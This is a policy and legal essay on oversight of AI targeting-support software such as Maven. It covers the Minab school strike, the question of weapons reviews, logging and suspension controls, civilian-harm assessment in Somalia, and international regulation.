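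Some reasons for scoring a target highly may not count in law. A program might give a refinery a high score because its exports pay for the war. The United States treats objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight as possible military objectives, but many other states and scholars reject that view when the link to military action is only financial. If coalition partners use the same target list, their lawyers need to know whether revenue contributed to the score.

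Multiplying confidence by importance raises another legal problem, because it lets a site's importance compensate for weak identification. Mill Basin, the invented site with a 45% chance of being correctly identified, tied with Harrow Yard because its importance was 80. A fixed standard of certainty doesn't allow this. Even lawyers who favour a variable standard would have to decide how much compensation is acceptable, and multiplying the two numbers sets that amount without their judgment.

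Under Article 57(3), if several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. The United States has disputed that this rule is customary law. States bound by it may overlook a choice the law requires when software scores one site at 6.2 and another at 6.0. If the scores are uncertain by a point, the advantages are similar, and the attacker should choose the site where an attack is expected to endanger civilians less.

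### The UN mission's findings on Minab

On 17 September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published the most prominent legal assessment of the Minab strike so far. The Indian Express article *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* explains that the mission applied the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and customary law, so its findings didn't depend on the United States having joined the protocol.

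According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission concluded that American forces carried out the strike, partly because the United States was the only party to the conflict with Tomahawk missiles. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and found no information that anyone was using it for military purposes. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, citing survivors who said that missiles had struck it twice. That conclusion ruled out a stray missile or incidental damage from the attack on the neighbouring base.

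According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the building was a lawful target. The mission called this failure reckless. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its view that US forces struck the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

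The finding on verification has strong support. The force had years to check a fixed building, and commercial satellite pictures and the school's website both showed it was a school. *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) reports that the lawyer Joseph Orenstein had already argued in March that failing to keep verified intelligence on such a site violates Article 57 on its own. In April, more than 100 US-based experts said that the strike likely violated the law of war, and that it could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

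Recklessness is harder to establish because it depends on what particular people knew. The 2019 remark about changes at the site shows that someone in the US government had noticed them, but the remark never reached commanders. CNN's report that commanders set aside alerts about old records would be much better evidence of awareness, if it is accurate. The mission's report, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), acknowledges that the mission had neither the Pentagon's investigation nor any answers from the United States to its questions. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal court requires to convict.

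The Straits Times reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while officials who described the Pentagon inquiry spoke of a building with an outdated classification. Both could be true, but they raise different legal questions. If the target was the building, planners had to verify its use. If it was the commander, they had to verify his presence and also weigh the advantage of killing him against the expected harm to everyone else there.

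Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Kumar cites the Red Cross's study of customary law and judgements of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which accept that it is. The US military generally uses "willfully" to mean intentionally. After American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found violations of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because it normally reserved that term for intentional acts. A failure to take precautions isn't automatically a war crime under either approach.

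The label "indiscriminate" is also open to question. People usually associate it with weapons or tactics that can't be aimed at a particular military target. At Minab, precise missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The protocol's definition includes attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", which could cover this case, but its list of grave breaches requires the attacker to know that an indiscriminate attack will cause excessive civilian harm. Even writers who don't defend the strike have criticized the mission. Opinio Juris calls the war-crimes analysis unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case.

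The US government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, noting that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The Pentagon declined to comment. Officials have also said that the United States does not target civilians, but this addresses intent, while the mission's main finding concerned the failure to verify.

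Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law can't give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. The Minab strike fits his argument about individual guilt, since outsiders still don't know what each person saw before approving it. It fits less well on verification, because much of the evidence that the building was a school was public within weeks.

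The people who planned and approved the attack had the duty to verify the target, whether people or software caused the error. The cause is disputed, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* casts doubt on whether the two can be separated, because such software influences how people process intelligence and make decisions.

### Whether decision-support software needs a weapons review

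Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't define those terms, and lawyers disagree about whether they include software that only makes recommendations.

Those who favour reviews can point to the words "means or method", which must cover more than weapons. Software that nominates hundreds of buildings influences what a force attacks at least as much as a new bomb does. They can also argue that lawyers who first encounter a program during a campaign can examine individual targets but have little chance to find out that it performs badly in snow. A review before purchase could require evidence of how the program performs in snow while the supplier still needs the contract.

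Opponents reply that a recommendation doesn't injure anyone. Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk from decision-support systems as indirect, because harm occurs only if people act on a mistaken output, whereas an autonomous weapon can itself attack on the basis of a mistake. Maps, binoculars and spreadsheets also influence targeting, and reviewing every such tool would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. It is also hard to say in advance whether the law prohibits a program's use, because a label that is harmless as a prompt for an analyst could be dangerous as the only basis for a strike.

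This last objection is a good reason to review the program together with its intended use. Article 36 already requires a state to consider the circumstances in which it would use a weapon. The comparison with binoculars is weaker, since binoculars don't propose a target or give it a confidence score. But opponents are right that the text doesn't clearly settle the matter, and a state that declined to review a mapping tool would have a respectable argument.

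A workable rule would require legal review of software that nominates, verifies or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, but not of software that only stores maps or schedules aircraft. A system such as Maven does several of these jobs, so lawyers would have to examine its functions separately. They would also have to decide which updates require another review, since developers may retrain a classifier overnight. It would be sensible to require one when the training data, the sensor or the permitted use changes.

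The United States isn't bound by treaty to follow Article 36, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. That policy also leaves unclear whether a program that only advises is part of a weapon system. Lawyers in any country can ask for the same evidence without settling that question, because commanders need it to comply with Article 57. The lawyers could, for example, approve a classifier to alert an analyst to possible transporters in daylight but prohibit its use as the only verification of a target.

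## Overseeing the system before and after strikes

A hurried unit might use a classifier as the sole check on a target even if lawyers approved it only for alerting analysts. Preventing this takes a series of controls, from the first approval of the software to an outside inquiry after a strike. The main US policy on autonomy in warfare, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons, so most controls on decision support have to come from elsewhere.

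### Approval for a stated purpose

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

Maven probably falls outside the directive, but only narrowly. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions identifying potential targets, pointing them out to an operator and prioritising them. Maven does similar work, but as separate software and not as part of a weapon. Even if the Pentagon decided that Maven was part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would not need the senior review, because the directive exempts such weapons.

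That review may also be rare. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required it, and the deputy secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need. The 2023 version of the directive added what Scharre (2023) calls the bureaucratic machinery to support reviews, so they may have become more common since. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

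On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

The boundary between advice and autonomy may move. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The doctrine outlines a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a program sends a target towards a strike unless somebody stops it, calling it decision support is hard to justify. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets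 autonomously.

For now, decision-support software is approved mainly through purchasing. The March 2026 memorandum that made Maven a program of record gave it stable funding, but funding a platform doesn't define what each function is for. Like legal review, approval should cover each function separately. An officer might approve the map for general use but refuse the ranking tool until someone has tested it.

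On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon office that manages unmanned systems the centre for autonomy strategy and investment. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office can also influence testing priorities. Because its job is to speed up adoption, it has a reason to prefer quick tests, so someone outside the office should decide whether a system has passed. The office is responsible for unmanned systems, which again leaves decision support to others.

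### Limits on use

People forget written limits under pressure, so the software should enforce them where it can. If the Harrow Yard classifier is approved only for April to October, the software could hide the classifier's labels in January, or show them with a warning that the analyst has to acknowledge.

Limits can come from government policy, a commander's orders or the supplier's contract. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). This weakens contracts as a source of limits. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon because it insisted that its models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to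 use force.

The government has a reasonable case that elected officials, not a company, should decide how a country fights. But a supplier may know better than anyone where its model fails. A contract could require the supplier to list conditions in which the model is unreliable and let a named official decide whether to use it in those conditions. The official would be accountable for ignoring the list.

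*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. That guidance had banned some uses of AI and required risk assessments for others. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the new text of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The new text does hold commanders accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, so they add little protection for families living beside targets abroad.

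The April doctrine is more relevant to them. It makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use, and warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply any.

### Authority to suspend

A commander can order staff to stop using a program, but a large headquarters may take days to agree that the order is needed. A force could instead name an officer who may suspend a single function, such as ranking, without asking permission. The officer needs testers to set an error limit before deployment, such as ten wrong cases in a weekly sample of 100, so that suspending a popular system doesn't look like a matter of personal opinion.

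The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, which cover decision support as well as weapons, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't name an officer to make that decision or set a limit that would trigger it. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, the June memorandum requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

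That protects soldiers from losing a system mid-battle because of a company's decision, but it also means that a supplier who finds a dangerous fault can't turn the function off itself. Suppliers often learn of faults first because they see problems from many units, so contracts should require them to report serious faults within hours to the officer who can suspend the function.

Suspending the software is realistic only if staff can manage without it. Suppose a team handles 400 nominations a day with it and 60 without. Suspension would mean losing 340 nominations a day, so the officer responsible would be under heavy pressure to wait for more evidence first. Maven has replaced several older systems, which makes it harder to work without it. Regular exercises with the software switched off would at least let the commander measure the loss.

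### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

An investigator has to establish what the approving officer saw at the time, which may differ from what the database shows now. For Harrow Yard, the log should keep the picture, the classifier's version and its score of 0.82, the depot entry and its age, and the combined figure of 0.90. It should also keep the site's rank, the weights behind it, and every warning, noting whether it appeared on the approval screen. It should record who changed or approved the file and how long each person had it open. Anyone correcting the log should add a new line and leave the old one in place.

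In the United States, the commands that use the software and the office that runs it hold these records, and inspectors or Congress have to get them from there. To check whether the logs are good enough, a tester can pick 20 old decisions at random and give their logs to an officer who wasn't there. If, in five of the 20 cases, the officer can't tell whether a warning appeared, the logs would probably be inadequate for an investigator too.

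The log should also record whether software detected the target, nominated it, ranked it or checked it. This field would be unusually valuable because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), The Intercept concluded that this lack of disclosure makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals from this field without telling an enemy anything about a particular sensor.

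### Checking nominations that nobody struck

A strike often destroys the evidence of what a building was, but analysts can take their time examining sites that the force nominated and didn't strike. A command can order this check on its own authority because its intelligence staff already have the files.

Rejected nominations are a poor guide to the accuracy of approved ones, since reviewers presumably rejected the worst. Approved targets that were not struck because of cloud or a shortage of aircraft are much better evidence. In an invented example, a force approves 750 targets, strikes 600 and leaves 150 for these reasons. Analysts check all 150 thoroughly and find that 12, or 8%, were wrongly described. If the struck targets were similar, the best estimate is that 48 of the 600 were also wrongly described, and the true number is probably between 30 and 80.

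Struck targets may differ from unstruck ones because planners usually strike the highest-ranked targets first, and those may have had better intelligence or more enthusiastic sponsors. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing targets of the same type and rank. They can avoid it by drawing a random sample of targets before approval and checking those thoroughly, which delays only the sampled targets.

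### The civilian-harm teams

After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian deaths. The teams mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be there and developed attack options with less risk to civilians.

Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People who spoke to Bloomberg for a story in the Los Angeles Times said he cut staff across several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, so keeping all ten people wouldn't have guaranteed that the site was reviewed.

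Ten people could not have looked closely at everything either. If each review took half an hour, the invented figure used earlier, 1,000 targets would take ten people more than four days, working 12 hours a day, and one person about six weeks. The team would have to choose the riskiest sites for close review, such as buildings next to houses, and one person could review only a small fraction of those before a war.

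One argument against the teams is that they could slow strikes down, and delay can get a force's own troops killed. Hegseth has complained publicly that some rules of engagement restrict soldiers too much. Another argument is that intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders already have a duty to spare civilians, so a separate team may duplicate their work or lead them to assume that somebody else has done it.

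At Minab, the other reviewers missed a school that was visible from space, which weakens the argument about duplication. Delay also matters less for a fixed building. But the officials said it was unclear whether the team would have questioned the site, and no public study compares strikes with and without such a review. The best argument for the teams is probably that they search for civilians without having to produce targets, since a second reviewer needs that independence.

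The Pentagon has expanded its written guidance, but few people remain whose main job is to apply it. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the key updates to the April doctrine include a greater focus on reducing civilian harm.

### Assessment after a strike

The command that carried out a strike normally also judges whether it killed civilians. US Africa Command assessed its own strikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025, which reportedly killed 10 to 12 civilians. It concluded that the evidence didn't meet its standard, which requires an allegation to be more likely true than false (a preponderance of evidence). UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, which relays an Al Jazeera report, adds that the command didn't disclose whether it had interviewed victims or witnesses.

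The command may be right about Jamaame. A UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 civilian deaths there over the following three days, but its figures covered ground fighting as well as airstrikes and couldn't show which forces were responsible.

However, the standard produces an undercount across many cases. Suppose a command receives 20 allegations, each with a 40% chance of being true. About eight are likely to be true, but the command confirms none because each falls short of the standard. It should therefore publish an estimated total as well as the confirmed cases. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is serious doubt, yet under this standard the same doubt after a strike leaves that person out of the count.

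Military and outside counts of civilian deaths can differ widely. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that declared or likely US actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians in 37 incidents. US forces had confirmed five deaths. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, some of which may be wrong, but it can use testimony that a military command never collects.

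An assessment can also be too narrow. The Pentagon investigated a 2018 strike in Somalia and acknowledged that it had killed a woman and a child, but found that the force had followed its standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). When a strike kills civilians even though staff followed the procedures, investigators should consider whether the procedures need to change. If the strike involved software, they should also establish whether the label was wrong, whether the record was old and whether any warning appeared.

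Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reports that Africa Command no longer gives complete information after strikes, and that some announcements omit the area and any assessment of casualties. Meanwhile, the campaign has grown, from 48 US strikes in Somalia under President Biden to at least 207 in President Trump's second term, by the journal's count.

### Outside investigators and the Barisha strike

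Inspectors general and the GAO can demand documents that journalists and casualty monitors can't. But journalists and monitors may find victims whom an official inquiry never contacted, as happened after a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. It reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

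The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is right, a classifier test would still count the detection as a success, because a vehicle was there. The mistake was in judging who was in it. Better detection gives a commander more objects to judge, often with less time for each, and can increase civilian deaths if the judging doesn't also improve. The published account doesn't show what else the commander knew about the vehicle, so it is hard to tell how much the software's detection contributed to the decision.

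### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published with Airwars in November 2026, also compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Manson dates the arrival to December 2017, at an airbase that US special forces used. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the figures that Bot Mutiny relays.

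| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death count more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

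Chance could explain part of the change in the rate. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Groups this small could fairly easily differ that much by luck. One very deadly strike can also change the number of deaths per strike considerably.

The rules also changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed the Obama-era rules requiring near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each.

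The timing makes the effects even harder to separate. The "before" period runs to December 2017, so it includes about nine months under the looser rules. If those months were already deadlier, the comparison understates the effect of the rules and Maven together. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 later strikes used Maven, so the article can't compare strikes with and without the software.

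Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and he doesn't claim to show that AI caused the deaths. He concludes only that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". If it had greatly reduced the risk of each strike, the reported rate of harm should have fallen unless something else pushed it up. The looser rules may have pushed it up, so the figures don't disprove Palantir's claim, but the claim still has no public support from the first places where the military used the software.

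Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a broader investigation of 884 air operations in those four countries. The investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm commanders may accept. It too used Airwars data, so it doesn't independently confirm the Somali figures.

The Pentagon could do a much better study by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. It would need about 200 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share that harm civilians. The Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, would supply enough strikes if the logs record what the software did. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that without such work nobody will know whether AI is helping or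 hurting.

### What Congress has done

Congress has several ways to get this information. Lawmakers have demanded the findings of the Minab inquiry, and the House bill described earlier would set a deadline for handing over the report. Admiral Cooper told members in May that he was committed to transparency, but it is still unclear how much of the report will become public. In September, Congress also heard from the witnesses who, as Oliverio reported, warned about human approval.

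Two laws already require reports on related subjects. The defence authorisation act for 2024 makes the Pentagon notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. Both requirements concern weapons, so the Pentagon can comply without mentioning the targets Maven nominates.

Congress could extend the annual report to decision support. A useful version would list each function in use, its approved purpose and who tested it. It would also give the number of suspensions and the error rate in sampled nominations. Details that would help an enemy would go in a classified annex.

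### Britain, NATO and Israel

*JSP 936*, the AI rulebook Britain's defence ministry published in 2024, applies to AI across defence, including both weapons and decision support. It requires each major defence organisation to make a senior officer responsible for AI, so a British investigator knows whom to contact first, but the published rules don't show how well units follow them.

In 2021, the NATO allies adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including traceability, reliability and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so its staff can now apply these principles to a specific system, though member nations still vet their own targets.

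Israel doesn't appear to have published a comparable policy on targeting software. After a strike, a fact-finding body under the General Staff can examine what happened and pass its findings to the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. When Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024, the military published findings and dismissed two officers within days. The response was exceptionally fast, perhaps because most of the victims were foreigners and their governments demanded answers, but it shows that a military can explain a mistake publicly during a war.

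### International measures

Governments have discussed military AI in several forums, which differ in whether they cover software that only advises.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes |
| REAIM summit documents, 2023–2026 | No | Yes |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Planned instrument on autonomous weapons, due by 2028 | Undecided | Apparently not |

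More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched. They agree that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life, and that training should reduce automation bias. They also agree that defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built a system, and that a force should be able to deactivate it. These commitments match most of the controls above, but no one checks whether states keep them.

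The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in 2023. In the statement from that meeting, states recognised that AI can influence human decisions and committed to keeping humans responsible for them. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed plan. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

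The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI asked states for their views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those uses include targeting software, but the resolution only began a discussion and created no duties.

Negotiators have gone furthest on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, met in Geneva and agreed to develop an instrument over two years. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the convention makes decisions by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, 163 states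 had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a General Assembly committee vote.

Even a strong treaty would probably not cover Maven. According to The Intercept, the definition used in the UN talks includes only a single system that both selects a target and strikes it. A state could stay outside the treaty by having a program nominate targets and a person approve them in seconds.

### Binding limits or freedom to move fast

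Supporters of binding limits doubt that voluntary principles will hold during a war. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The nearest argument about decision support comes from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, which warns that automation bias could lead to failures even with humans in the loop (Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*).

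Opponents answer that restraint can also harm people. The April doctrine predicts that AI will improve the targeting process and argues that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require fully autonomous systems. If software identifies targets more accurately than tired staff do, a rule against using it will cause mistakes. A country that follows the rule may also lose to one that doesn't.

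The accuracy argument against limits assumes that people using the software make fewer wrongful strikes than people without it, which nobody has shown publicly. The argument is also weaker against some limits than others. Logging a decision or sampling old nominations takes an operator almost no time, and a compulsory half-hour review is a problem mainly when time is short. A sensible law could require logs and sampling everywhere and vary the length of review with the time available.

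Such a law would be difficult to enforce between states. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether an officer studied a file for 20 seconds or 30 minutes. They would have to rely on logs that the inspected state had written and kept, so a treaty on decision support would need common rules for those logs and a way to detect changes to them.
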